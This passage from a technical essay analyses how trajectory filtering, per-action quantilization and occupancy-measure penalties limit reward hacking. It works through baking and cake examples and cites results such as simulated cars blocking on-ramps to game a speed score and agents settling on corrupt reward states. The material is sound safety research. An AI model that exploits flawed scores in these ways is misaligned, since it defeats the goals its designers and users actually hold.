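| People | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Filtering, p = 0.1 | 100% | 2.30 | 0 |
| Per-action, r = 0.794, exact scorer | 12.6% | 0.003 | 0 |
| Per-action, r = 0.1, exact scorer | 100% | 2.30 | 0 |
| Per-action, r = 0.1, noisy scorer | 100% | 2.30 | up to 20.7 |

The last row assumes that the noise is too small to hide the right action at step seven, and that the scorer makes the same errors every time, as a trained network generally does when given the same input. If the errors were independent across attempts, the top-scoring action would vary and behavior would stay human on average.

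The wasted nats weaken the protection against hidden harm, though they don't lower the score. Suppose one of the ten actions at step three damages something the scorer doesn't check. People choose that action 10% of the time, and it appears in 10% of the kept attempts, but a system with a noisy scorer might choose it every time.

Filtering also adds some sampling noise. With 100 kept attempts, each action at an irrelevant step appears about ten times, give or take three. A policy that copies these frequencies exactly will differ from human behavior by about 0.045 nats per step, or 0.4 nats over the nine irrelevant steps.

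Filtering too strictly can also use part of the budget on a step that doesn't matter. At p = 0.05, there are twice as many successes as the filter can keep. If the judge slightly prefers a flourish that half of people add at step three, the filter keeps only the successes with that flourish. The budget then grows to 3.00 nats, of which 0.69 goes to step three.

Splitting the budget evenly across steps works well when every step matters equally. Suppose success requires the right action at all ten steps, and people get each one right 79.4% of the time, so 10% succeed. Each right action multiplies V by 1.26, and filtering at p = 0.1 puts 0.23 nats into every step. Per-action quantilization at r = 0.794 with an exact scorer does the same thing, and both always succeed. With more steps, each step gets a smaller share of the budget. On the 100-choice wedding cake, filtering at p = 0.01 averages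 only 0.046 nats per choice.

### How concentrated the important steps are

Language-model reasoning seems closer to the task with one decisive step than to the one where all steps matter equally. Bachmann and colleagues found sharp rises in V within a few tokens in 36% to 62% of correct solutions, depending on the model. They conclude that most of the difficulty lies in a few key steps.

A single token can also greatly reduce a model's chance of answering correctly. Ko and colleagues took wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to grade-school math problems and located the first token where this chance dropped sharply. The model reached the correct answer 60% of the time when restarted just before that token and 23% of the time when restarted just after it.

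Some training methods target such tokens directly. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft language model, calls them *pivotal tokens* and describes a method that searches for them and builds training pairs. Each pair contrasts a token that raises the chance of success with one that lowers it.

Finding these steps can take a lot of computation. Ko and colleagues needed 4,047 hours on high-end graphics processors to estimate V token by token for 230 problems and seven models. Filtering doesn't require estimating V(h), because sorting finished attempts by outcome automatically directs its budget to these steps.

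Bachmann and colleagues also tried selecting step by step. They drew candidates for the next piece of a solution, estimated V after each, kept the best one and continued from there. V rose almost steadily in the resulting solutions, without the detours that ordinary correct solutions contain.

Reinforcement learning provides another test because it can amount to repeated filtering. Russo shows that the simplest policy-gradient method, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, moves a policy in the same direction as training it to imitate its own successes. But the policy-gradient method collects new attempts after every update.

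*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter language model before and after more elaborate training of this kind, with rewards based on checking the final answers. One version of the training left the model's choices almost unchanged at over 98% of token positions, and another, with looser limits on each update, did so at over 83%.

The few changed positions accounted for the improvement. When the original model wrote the solutions but the more tightly constrained trained model supplied just under 4% of the tokens, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 8% to over 25%, about the trained model's own level. Replacing 5% of the trained model's tokens with the original model's choices brought accuracy back down to about 8%. The experiment chose positions where the two models disagreed and didn't measure V at those positions, so it supports the general pattern but doesn't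 test the formula.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given texts, changed far more positions in the Qwen team's comparison. Trajectory filtering also ends with imitation, so it could have the same effect on a model that doesn't already behave like the demonstrators. The log(1/p) budget measures distance from the demonstrators. A model that starts out behaving differently from them has to change wherever it differs, including at steps that don't affect the outcome.

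## How does each method change the situations the system ends up in?

Each action affects which situation comes next, so choosing actions differently also changes which situations the system reaches. Filtering whole demonstrations mostly leads to situations that people reach at least occasionally, while quantilizing each action can lead to situations that almost nobody has reached.

Let H_t(s) be the share of human attempts that are in state s at step t, and let V_t(s) be the share of those attempts that end in the kept fraction. (V_t(s) is the chance of being kept, V(h), averaged over the histories that lead to s.) A share H_t(s) × V_t(s) of all human attempts both pass through s at step t and end in the kept fraction. Dividing by p gives the state's frequency among kept attempts:

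Q_t(s) = H_t(s) × V_t(s)/p.

Filtering makes a state at most 1/p times as common as it is among people, because V_t(s) is at most 1. It makes states with poor prospects rarer. If 50 of the 1,000 bakers see smoke from the oven after ten minutes, and only one of them bakes a top-100 loaf, this smoke occurs in 5% of all attempts but 1% of the kept ones.

Filtering's limit of 1/p is the same at every step, whereas per-action quantilization's limit after t actions is (1/r)^t. That limit applies to states as well as histories, because a state's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the histories that lead to it. With r = 0.5 and p = 0.01, the per-action limit is stricter than filtering's limit of 100 for the first six actions, when it is at most 64, and looser from the seventh action on.

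In the wedding cake example, people choose well half the time, so they start with twenty good choices in a row about once in a million attempts. Per-action quantilization at r = 0.5 reaches this state every time. Filtering at p = 0.01 can reach it at most about once in 10,000 attempts, and actually does so about once in 29,000, because only 36% of cakes that start this well finish in the top 1%.

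An improbable history can lead to an ordinary state. Suppose a baker makes one loaf after another and cleans the kitchen each time. Twenty good loaves in a row may be a one-in-a-million run, but the twenty-first still starts in a clean kitchen, as it does for every other baker. The per-action limit matters when the state depends on earlier actions, as it does with a half-finished cake.

### Why rarely visited states are a problem

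A state that people reach once in a million attempts will probably not appear among 100,000 recorded attempts. Filtering guarantees some data on every state that the kept attempts reach. If a state appears in 5% of the attempts kept at p = 0.01, it appears in at least 0.05% of all attempts, which is 50 of the 100,000. Per-action quantilization guarantees no such minimum for the states it reaches, and both its human model and its scorer have to extrapolate where data are missing.

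It may be unclear what the human model should predict. Bakers differ in skill, so one who has just made twenty good choices is probably an expert. "What a person would do here" could mean what that expert would do next, or what an average baker would do if handed the cake. The two can differ a lot, and we can't tell which one the model has learned from records that contain no cake like this.

A good imitator also has to allow for actions that people would never take. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrators and gives simpler ones more initial weight. Their argument runs as follows:

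1. Take any hypothesis about how people behave, and any simple event that has not happened yet.
2. A second hypothesis makes identical predictions until the event, and afterward predicts that people will maximize the score.
3. The second hypothesis is only slightly more complicated, so its initial weight is smaller by a fixed factor. No record made before the event can count against it.
4. After the event, the imitator therefore gives score-maximizing behavior a real probability, even if people would never behave that way.

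More records help only by leaving fewer simple events that have yet to occur, and this happens extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

This undermines the quantilizer's guarantee, which limits an action's probability only relative to the probability the *model* gives it. If the model gives 5% to an action no person would take, r = 0.05 lets the system take it every time. Filtering recorded attempts doesn't have this weakness at the selection stage, because a person performed every attempt it keeps. But the policy trained on those attempts can still choose actions no person would take when it reaches states that the attempts never did.

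Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument by fine-tuning a language model with a penalty for departing from a predictive model, Mixtral-8x7B. The predictive model tended not to rule out simple behaviors, and the trained system exploited this, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but they could not test it because computing it exactly is intractable.

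### Filtering discards examples of recovery

Filtering keeps a share of the recorded visits to each state s equal to exactly V_t(s). It therefore discards the largest share of data from the states where attempts are most likely to fail.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 bakers add far too much water. Five of them still bake a top-100 loaf, 60 rescue an acceptable one, and 35 fail. Filtering at p = 0.1 cuts the share of attempts with soaked dough from 10% to 5%. But it also cuts the number of examples of how to handle soaked dough from 100 to five, and removes all 60 acceptable rescues. At p = 0.01, perhaps none of the kept attempts includes soaked dough.

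This shortage matters because the trained policy can soak the dough through its own copying errors, which can multiply once it leaves familiar states. *CCDP* (2025), a paper on robot policies that recover from failed actions, notes that robots, too, usually have only successful demonstrations to learn from. They can learn recovery from demonstrations that include failures, but these are harder to collect. They can also explore failures themselves, but this requires a model of the environment or long and possibly dangerous training. *CCDP* instead steers the robot toward other actions found in the demonstrations, including uncommon ones. This assumes that some demonstration contains a working action, which a strict filter may have removed.

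Per-action quantilization learns from all 100 examples of soaked dough, so its scorer can compare the outcomes of good and bad responses. Filtering makes the system less likely to get into unfamiliar trouble, but also less prepared to handle it. Keeping a larger fraction p of the demonstrations preserves more recoveries but lowers the average score.

### Limiting the states instead of the actions

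A designer can also limit the states directly. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, penalize a policy for visiting different states and taking different actions in them than a trusted base policy does. They measure this with the *occupancy measure*, the share of time a policy spends in each state taking each action:

μ(s,a) = (1 − γ) × expected sum over t of γ^t × [1 if the policy is in s and takes a at step t, otherwise 0].

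The discount γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, the occupancy measure determines a policy's average reward, so two policies with the same occupancy measure do equally well on every such reward, including the one the designer intended but didn't specify.

Even if two policies choose actions with similar probabilities in each state, the system can end up in different states. In one simulation, a policy gives insulin to patients with diabetes, and the score puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. One policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy in any given state, but the small reductions added up, and typical glucose levels ended far outside the healthy range.

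Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that a penalty on differences in action probabilities can't guarantee an improvement in general. In their counterexample, the base policy leaves a good state for a bad one with probability 1 − γ at each step and can never return. With γ = 0.99, that is a 1% chance per step. A policy that doubles this chance to 2% differs from the base policy by only 0.004 nats at each step in the good state, but the bad state's share of the discounted time spent in the two states rises from 50% to 67%. Moving γ closer to 1 shrinks the difference per step toward zero, while the shift in time stays about the same.

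Per-action quantilization at r = 0.5 would produce exactly this policy. The flawed score is higher for the bad state, so the quantilizer ranks leaving first and doubles its probability from 1% to 2%.

Filtering limits how much more common any whole attempt can become, and this limit carries over to states. At any step, filtering makes each combination of state and action at most 1/p times as common, so that combination's share of the time also becomes at most 1/p times as large.

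The occupancy penalty comes with a guarantee. Let ρ be the correlation between the score and the true reward under the base policy, and measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (gain in score − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)),

where χ² is the average of the new occupancy divided by the old, minus 1, under the new policy. The policy must never do anything the base policy never does.

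The formula also applies to trajectory filtering if a whole attempt counts as a single action. Keeping the top tenth of attempts (p = 0.1) makes each kept attempt ten times as likely as before, so χ² = 9. If scores follow a bell curve, the kept attempts average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of ρ = 0.9, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least (1.755 − 1.308)/0.9 ≈ 0.5 standard deviations. Below a correlation of about 0.81, it no longer guarantees any gain.

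### How well the occupancy penalty works

Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty in simulated traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose control and a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. Each score was flawed in a different way. The traffic score, for example, measured average speed, but the true goal was short commutes. Without a penalty, the autonomous cars learned to block the highway's on-ramps, which kept highway traffic fast but left the cars behind them stuck. Human drivers almost never stop on an on-ramp indefinitely, so this behavior leads to states that the base policy, a model of human driving, hardly ever visits.

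The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with χ² penalties of the best strength for each task. Higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on action probabilities | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
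| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The occupancy penalty did better than the penalty on action probabilities in all four tasks, though only slightly in traffic. In glucose control, it achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward, while the other penalty achieved none. In the pandemic task, the occupancy penalty achieved only 11%. These figures are too optimistic for both penalties, because choosing the best strength required the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have.

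For a language model writing text, the two penalties are the same when they use KL divergence. Each partial text can arise from only one sequence of tokens, so the state contains the whole history. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the penalties to differ once models hold longer conversations or use tools, because the model's own tokens then no longer fully determine the state.

Occupancy is also harder to measure than action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratios with a second network, trained to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that policies trained this way still sometimes did things the base policy never did, because the second network had too little training to detect them. Training it more thoroughly greatly reduced this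 behavior. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the network detected no such behavior, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may have missed it.

Their own method trains the policy against the worst reward that has a given correlation with the score. It gave better worst-case results than the original penalty, but it relies on the same estimated ratios.

A more basic objection is that a good improvement may require going further from the base policy than exploiting the score does. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested this in four small grid worlds. In one, the agent should push a box upward, but a faulty button at the bottom gives extra points. For each world they compared three policies:

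- a safe policy, trained where the exploit wasn't available;
- an exploiting policy, trained on the flawed score;
- a good policy, trained on the true reward.

They then tested whether any strength of occupancy penalty, measured relative to the safe policy, would rank the good policy above the other two. The table shows how many of ten repetitions had such a strength when the penalty was the square root of χ². The policies either chose actions with a probability that rose with the action's estimated value (soft choice) or usually took the best action and occasionally a random one (mostly greedy).

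| Grid world | Soft choice | Mostly greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Box moving | 0% | 60% |
| Absent supervisor | 100% | 40% |
| Tomato watering | 0% | 30% |
| Rocks and diamonds | 0% | 0% |

Suppose the good policy scores 2 points more than the safe one and is 4 units away from it, while the exploiting policy scores 10 points more than the safe one and is 6 units away. The good policy beats the safe one only if the penalty is below 0.5 points per unit, and beats the exploiting one only if the penalty is above 4, so no penalty makes the good policy the best of the three.

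The test only ranks three existing policies and doesn't train any with the penalty, so it could miss a fourth policy that improves on the safe one without exploiting the score. Training with the penalty did produce a large improvement in Laidlaw and colleagues' version of the tomato task. Still, the test shows that staying close to trusted behavior favors good improvements only if they are closer to that behavior than the exploits are, or score nearly as well as the exploits do. Filtering similarly depends on how common exploits are compared with excellent attempts. If one attempt in 100 exploits the judge and only one in 10,000 is truly excellent, the top hundredth can consist almost entirely of exploits.

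### Quantilizing over states

Two designs apply the quantilizer's reasoning to states instead of to trajectories or single actions.

The *quantilal policy* is the one that best trades off the score against the largest ratio between the system's time in a state and people's. That ratio caps hidden costs that add up across states, and the total reaches the cap if all the cost sits in the state whose share has grown most. If Z(s) is the discounted share of time spent in state s, the quantilal policy maximizes

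average reward − η × largest ratio of the policy's Z(s) to people's Z(s),

where η sets how heavily the hidden cost counts.

Suppose people spend 90% of their time at an ordinary counter, 9% at a pastry bench and 1% at an open flame, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 per minute. With η = 0.05, the best division of time is 90% at the bench and 10% at the flame, each ten times the human share. This division scores 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6, compared with 0.11 − 0.05 = 0.06 for copying people. It is the same as ordinary quantilization of the states with a fraction of 0.1.

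But the kitchen limits how a system can divide its time. If every minute at the flame takes 19 minutes of preparation at the counter, the system can spend at most 5% of its time at the flame, and the quantilal policy then gives the best division of time possible in that kitchen.

The quantilal policy may need to choose actions randomly, but its choices don't need to depend on how the system reached a state. Averaging those choices over all the histories that lead to the same state at the same time doesn't change the time spent in each state, so the reward and the worst-case hidden cost stay the same.

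This design would let the baker make twenty good loaves in a row, since each starts in an ordinary kitchen, but would never let the system enter a state that people never enter. It does not protect against harm that depends on the sequence of actions if the state keeps no record of that sequence, as with the trades that spell out a dangerous program.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, use randomness differently. In their setting, the observed reward is wrong in a few unknown states. Their simplest agent explores every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least δ, goes there and stays. The base distribution is uniform over states, so human behavior plays no role.

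The guarantee requires many good states and few corrupt ones. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and for any δ in that range, at most a fraction δ of the states may have a true reward below δ. With one corrupt state among 1,000, the best threshold is about 0.97. At least 32 states meet it, so the agent picks the corrupt one at most about 3% of the time, and its average true reward is within about 0.06 of the best possible.

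It matters that the random choice is among states rather than actions. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 others lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. Choosing randomly among the actions almost always leads to the corrupt state, and quantilizing them makes that outcome even more likely, because the 99 bad actions rank highest. Choosing randomly between the two states gives the good one half the time.

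Everitt and colleagues point out that sampling from the highest-scoring *policies* has the same weakness, because many different policies may get their reward from the same corrupt state. Trajectory filtering also has this weakness to the extent that people's highest-scoring attempts get their reward from the same corrupt state.

Most tasks don't allow an agent to stay in one good state, so Everitt and colleagues also define a general version. It chooses among policies that draw their rewards from separate sets of states and favors those whose rewards come from more states. They consider it impractical because it requires estimating the value of every policy that doesn't change over time.

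A test of the simple version used a small grid with one corrupt tile, which appeared to be worth 1 but was really worth 0. With four good tiles worth 0.9 each, the quantilizing agent averaged a true reward of 0.67 to 0.77, depending on δ, while an ordinary learning agent averaged 0.01. The quantilizing agent's results varied widely between runs because they depended on which tile it picked.

With only one good tile, the agent's average fell to 0.38 at δ = 0.2 and to 0.05 at δ = 0.8. Choosing the good tile and the corrupt one equally often would have given 0.45, so at the higher threshold the agent settled on the corrupt tile in most runs.

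## When does a step-by-step policy reproduce the selection of whole trajectories?

Trajectory filtering ends by training a policy on the kept attempts, one action at a time. Whether that policy stays within the 1/p cap depends on how much luck the task involves, what the policy can observe and how well it learns. The next section covers luck. This one assumes that every attempt starts in the same situation and that an action always has the same effect. The proofs and worked numbers are original unless the text names a paper.

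### A policy that remembers everything

Let Q(τ) be the probability of a whole attempt τ after filtering. Suppose the policy sees the full history h and has learned the kept behavior perfectly, so that it takes each action a with probability Q(a|h), the fraction of kept attempts with history h that continue with a.

1. The environment adds no randomness, so the probability that the policy produces τ is the product of its action probabilities, Q(a₁) × Q(a₂|a₁) × … × Q(a_T|a₁,…,a_{T−1}).
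2. By the definition of conditional probability, this product equals Q(τ).

The policy therefore produces every kept attempt exactly 1/p times as often as people do and never produces a discarded one. It can't reach a history that doesn't occur in the kept attempts, so its behavior there doesn't matter.

A language model that writes text with no outside input meets both conditions, because its environment only appends the chosen token to the text and the model sees all the text so far. If the filter keeps a tenth of the answers to a prompt and the model learns their distribution perfectly, no answer becomes more than ten times as likely as before. If the filter pools answers to many prompts, the limit for each prompt depends on the share of its answers that are kept. On a hard prompt where only one answer in 1,000 passes, an answer can become 1,000 times as likely.

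The model must also sample from the probabilities it learned. Many systems sample at a lower temperature, which favors the likelier tokens at every step, so the resulting texts no longer follow the filtered distribution. User replies or tool results also cause a mismatch with that distribution if they are unpredictable.

### How a memoryless policy can lose the selection

Suppose a baker makes two loaves, each of type A or type B, and the judge wants a matching pair. Human bakers choose at random both times, so AA, AB, BA and BB each make up a quarter of attempts. Filtering at p = 0.5 keeps the best half of attempts, AA and BB.

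A policy with memory picks the first type at random and then repeats it. But if the baker puts the first loaf away and cleans the kitchen, a policy without memory sees only the clean kitchen when it chooses the second. Half of the second loaves in the kept attempts are A and half are B, so the trained policy again picks evenly. It produces all four pairs equally often, just as people did before filtering. More data won't restore the effect of the filtering, because no memoryless policy fits the kept attempts any better.

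*Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem for a robot that has to get around an obstacle. Some demonstrators go left and some go right, and each commits to a side, so their later actions depend on their earlier ones. A robot that doesn't commit may switch back and forth and hit the obstacle. The paper also gives an example in which two behaviors match at every time step but differ as whole trajectories, even though the environment has no memory.

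A memoryless policy can also make rare trajectories common. Suppose half of bakers put nuts in the dough, and each baker later decides whether to print a nut warning on the label. Bakers get the label wrong once in a million loaves. A policy that can't tell from the finished loaf whether it contains nuts will print the warning half the time, and half of its labels will be wrong. Its error rate is 500,000 times the human rate, even if the filter removed every mislabeled loaf from the training data.

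In both examples, the policy joins the start of one demonstration to the end of another. This stitching can also produce attempts that are better than any of the demonstrations.

### What a memoryless policy preserves

A memoryless policy does better if it knows the time and sees the full state, meaning everything in the present situation that affects how the environment will respond. Let Q_t(s) be the share of kept attempts that are in state s at step t, and Q_t(s,a) the share that are in s and take action a at that step. The trained policy takes a with probability Q_t(s,a)/Q_t(s).

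1. At the first step, the policy and the kept attempts are in the same state.
2. If the policy is in each state as often as the kept attempts at step t, it also takes each action there as often, because Q_t(s) × Q_t(s,a)/Q_t(s) = Q_t(s,a).
3. The state and action determine the next state, so the frequencies also match at step t + 1.

The step-by-step policy therefore preserves how often each state and action occurs at each time. More generally, for any policy, however much of the history it uses, there is a policy that depends only on the current state and time and produces the same frequencies. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, credit this result to a 1994 textbook by Martin Puterman.

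The memoryless policy also preserves the average of any quantity that is summed over steps. If the judge's score is a sum of marks for individual steps, the policy has the same average score as the kept attempts. If hidden costs are also summed over steps and are never negative, their average is still at most 1/p times the human average.

A policy whose only input is which choice comes next doesn't preserve properties of the whole plan. On the wedding cake with 100 independent choices, filtering at p = 0.01 keeps cakes that average 63.3 good choices. The policy makes a good choice 63.3% of the time at every step, regardless of what has happened so far.

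| | Filtered cakes | Memoryless policy trained on them |
|---|---|---|
| Average good choices | 63.3 | 63.3 |
| Cakes with fewer than 62 good choices | none | 35% |
| Cakes with 80 or more good choices | 1 in 18 million | 1 in 4,400 |
| Largest probability ratio | 100 | 1.7 × 10^10 |
| KL divergence from people (nats) | 4.6 | 3.6 |

The average score is unchanged, but about a third of the cakes would have failed the filter. Tall cakes that topple are about 4,000 times as common as under filtering. The KL divergence falls by about 1 nat because the choices no longer depend on one another. Anyone who checked only the average score and the KL divergence would conclude that training had gone well.

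It also matters whether the policy knows the time step, and robot policies usually don't. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) describe people guiding a robot to open a drawer in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* At the handle, people pause for several steps before they pull. Suppose the pause always lasts ten steps and nothing visible changes during it. The demonstrations then contain ten waits for every pull, so a memoryless policy pulls with probability 1/11 at each step. It waits ten steps on average, but 9% of the time it pulls immediately, and 13.5% of the time it waits more than twenty steps. In the actual task, the memoryless policy left the demonstrated path at this point and reached unfamiliar states.

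### What the policy has to remember

Most tasks don't require the policy to remember the full history. Filtering multiplies the human probability of an action by V(h,a)/V(h), where V is the chance that the demonstration will be kept. The policy therefore needs to remember only what affects people's next action or the chance of being kept. In the matching loaves example, it needs to remember the type of the first loaf. In the cake example, it needs to remember the number of good choices so far, because people's choices don't depend on the past and the judge only counts the good ones.

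A cake policy that is given the number of good choices so far reproduces filtering exactly. If 61 of the first 99 choices were good, the last one must also be good for the cake to be in the kept fraction, so the policy always makes a good choice. If 70 were good, the cake will be kept whatever the last choice is, so the policy picks at random as people do. The policy needs to cover only 5,050 combinations of step and count, whereas there are 2^99 possible histories before the last choice alone.

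A step-by-step policy can reproduce the selection of whole trajectories if the score so far is added to the state, provided that the score is a sum over steps and the demonstrators' actions depend only on the state and the time. If their actions also depend on their past, the trajectories may differ, but Lazzati and Metelli prove that the distribution of final scores still matches exactly. They also construct a three-step task in which no memoryless policy comes close to the demonstrators' distribution of scores.

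*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* studies policies conditioned on a target final score. These policies use the same idea when they subtract the reward already earned from the target. If the environment is deterministic and people sometimes reach the best possible score from a given start, such a policy always reaches it from that start.

Lazzati and Metelli compared plain behavior cloning with a version that also sees the score so far, on 50 small random tasks with two states, two actions and five steps. The demonstrators' actions depended on their histories. The error is the Wasserstein distance between the demonstrator's and the imitator's score distributions, which is how far one would have to be shifted to match the other.

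| Demonstrations | Plain cloning | Cloning with the score so far |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.099 | 0.081 |
| 300 | 0.072 | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | 0.068 | 0.005 |

Plain cloning stopped improving early because its remaining error came from information missing from its input. When the demonstrators were themselves memoryless, plain cloning was slightly better at every sample size because it had less to learn. With 300 states instead of two, both methods still had errors of about 0.17 after 10,000 demonstrations.

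If nearly every history has a different score, storing the score so far takes as much room as storing the history. Lazzati and Metelli therefore round the reward at each step, which adds an error of at most the number of steps times the rounding interval. The score so far also doesn't help with the matching loaves, because the judge gives no marks until both are finished.

A longer memory would help there, but it makes learning harder. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so most rarely or never appear in the data. Lazzati and Metelli prove that in some tasks with S states and T steps, (S − 1)^(T−1) − 1 demonstrations are too few for any algorithm to match the exact distribution of scores reliably, even if it knows how the environment works. With 11 states and 10 steps, that is just under a billion demonstrations. Lazzati and colleagues report that robot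 policies that see the full history usually perform very poorly, which they attribute to this shortage of data.

Another remedy is *action chunking*, in which the policy chooses several actions at once and carries them out before choosing again. A policy that chooses both loaves together produces AA or BB every time. Chunking preserves correlations within a chunk but not between chunks. Suppose four loaves have to match and people choose the type of each loaf at random, so one attempt in eight succeeds. A memoryless policy trained on the successes does no better. With chunks of two loaves it succeeds half the time, and with a chunk of four it always succeeds.

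These limits may also affect the memoryless networks that Carey trained on filtered demonstrations, depending on how much of the relevant past each task's state shows.

### What the policy gets wrong

A real policy learns from a limited number of demonstrations and makes mistakes. The traditional worry is that these mistakes compound, so that the performance loss grows with the square of the task's length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that training with the usual objective, the negative log-probability of the recorded actions, can avoid this growth.

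The log-probability of a whole attempt is the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions, plus terms for the environment that don't depend on the policy. Training on single actions therefore fits the distribution of whole attempts by maximum likelihood.

Foster and colleagues measure the remaining error by the *squared Hellinger distance*, the sum over all attempts of (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))², where P is the learned distribution and Q is the one to copy. It is 0 if the two are identical and 2 if they have no attempt in common. With n demonstrations and M candidate policies, it satisfies

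squared Hellinger distance ≤ 2 × ln(M/δ)/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of steps doesn't appear. With a million candidates, δ = 0.01 and 1,000 kept demonstrations, the bound is 0.037 for both a four-step loaf and a four-hundred-step cake. No event can then differ in probability by more than 0.19 between the learned and the kept behavior.

The result requires one of the candidate policies to match the behavior being copied. Here, the policy must match the *filtered* behavior, which may need memory even if people's own behavior doesn't. For the matching loaves, the best memoryless policy has a squared Hellinger distance of 0.59 from the filtered behavior, however many demonstrations it learns from. When no candidate fits exactly, a small error per step can again lead to a loss that grows with the length of the task. The loss doesn't grow this way if some candidate is close to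 the demonstrators in χ² divergence over whole trajectories.

The number of candidates, M, must not grow with the length of the trajectory either. This is plausible when a single network chooses the actions at every step. If each step has its own rule, ln M grows in proportion to the number of steps, and so does the bound.

The loss in score stays independent of length only if the total score also has a fixed range. If the demonstrators always act the same way in the same state, the loss is at most four times this range times the squared Hellinger distance, so it shrinks like 1/n. Filtered behavior usually still varies, and then the loss can shrink as slowly as 1/√n. Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this slower rate in general, even if it can ask the demonstrators for advice during training. The part of the loss that shrinks at the slower rate is smaller when scores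 vary less, which favors filtering. In the wedding cake example, the standard deviation of the score is 5 for people's cakes and 1.5 for the kept cakes.

Foster and colleagues trained networks to imitate other networks on tasks of different lengths. The imitator's loss relative to its demonstrator didn't grow noticeably with length for a simulated walking figure or the Atari game Beamrider, but it did grow when the task was to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. Longer bracket sequences required a more complex network, which fits the theory. Filtered behavior could have the same problem if longer tasks require the policy to keep track of more.

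### Small errors and rare disasters

A policy can have a small average error and still exceed the 1/p cap. People cause the ten-step kitchen disaster once in ten billion attempts, and filtering at p = 0.01 raises that to at most once in 100 million. Suppose a policy copies the kept attempts perfectly 99.9% of the time and otherwise causes the disaster. It then causes the disaster ten million times as often as people do. But it still gives each kept attempt 0.999 times the right probability, which adds only 0.001 nats to its loss per demonstration. Over 1,000 demonstrations that totals 1 nat, which is too little to rule the policy out.

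The loss allows this because it heavily penalizes a policy for giving a recorded action too little probability but barely penalizes it for giving a little probability to unrecorded actions. Neural networks that choose among a fixed set of actions normally give every action some probability. If 0.1% goes to unrecorded actions at each step, about a third of 400-step attempts will contain at least one.

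Foster and colleagues use an inequality that shows what remains of the quantilizer's guarantee. For a hidden cost between 0 and R,

average cost under the learned policy ≤ 2 × average cost in the kept attempts + R × squared Hellinger distance.

The kept attempts cause, on average, at most 1/p times as much harm as human attempts do, so the first term is at most 2/p times the human average. For common harms this may be good enough. For the disaster, the first term is 2 in 100 million and the second is up to 0.037. Reducing the second term to 1 in 100 million would take about 3.7 billion kept demonstrations, or 370 billion human attempts at p = 0.01.

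The designer can sometimes enforce a cap directly. When a language model learns from its own best answers, the designer can compute the probability of any new answer under both the original and the trained model. Discarding every answer that the trained model makes more than 1/p times as likely as the original did, and sampling again, restores nearly the same cap. If this discards one answer in ten, the largest remaining ratio is 1/(0.9p). When the base distribution is human behavior, the designer has to estimate the original probabilities with a model of that behavior, so the accuracy of the cap depends on the accuracy of the model.

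### Error growth in continuous control

Baking choices and text tokens are discrete, so a policy can choose exactly the right one. A steering angle or motor force will nearly always be slightly off, and the environment may amplify the error. If an error of a thousandth of a millimeter doubles at every step, it reaches a meter after twenty steps.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) builds on a result by Simchowitz and colleagues (2025) that errors can grow exponentially with the length of a task, even if the demonstrator recovers well from disturbances. In systems where disturbances fade without correction, the result covers only learners that produce smooth, memoryless policies whose randomness doesn't depend on the state. In systems that need constant correction, it covers every algorithm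 that learns only from ordinary demonstrations. These are worst cases, so a particular robot may do much better.

Chunking helps in the first kind of system. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the policy carries out long enough chunks, its error during a run is at most a constant times its error on the demonstrations, whatever the length of the task. The chunks can be fairly short, but the policy has to carry out each one without correction. Predicting a chunk and using only its first action doesn't keep the error from growing with the length of the task. Robots often meet the stability condition because a separate controller moves the arm to whatever position the policy requests.

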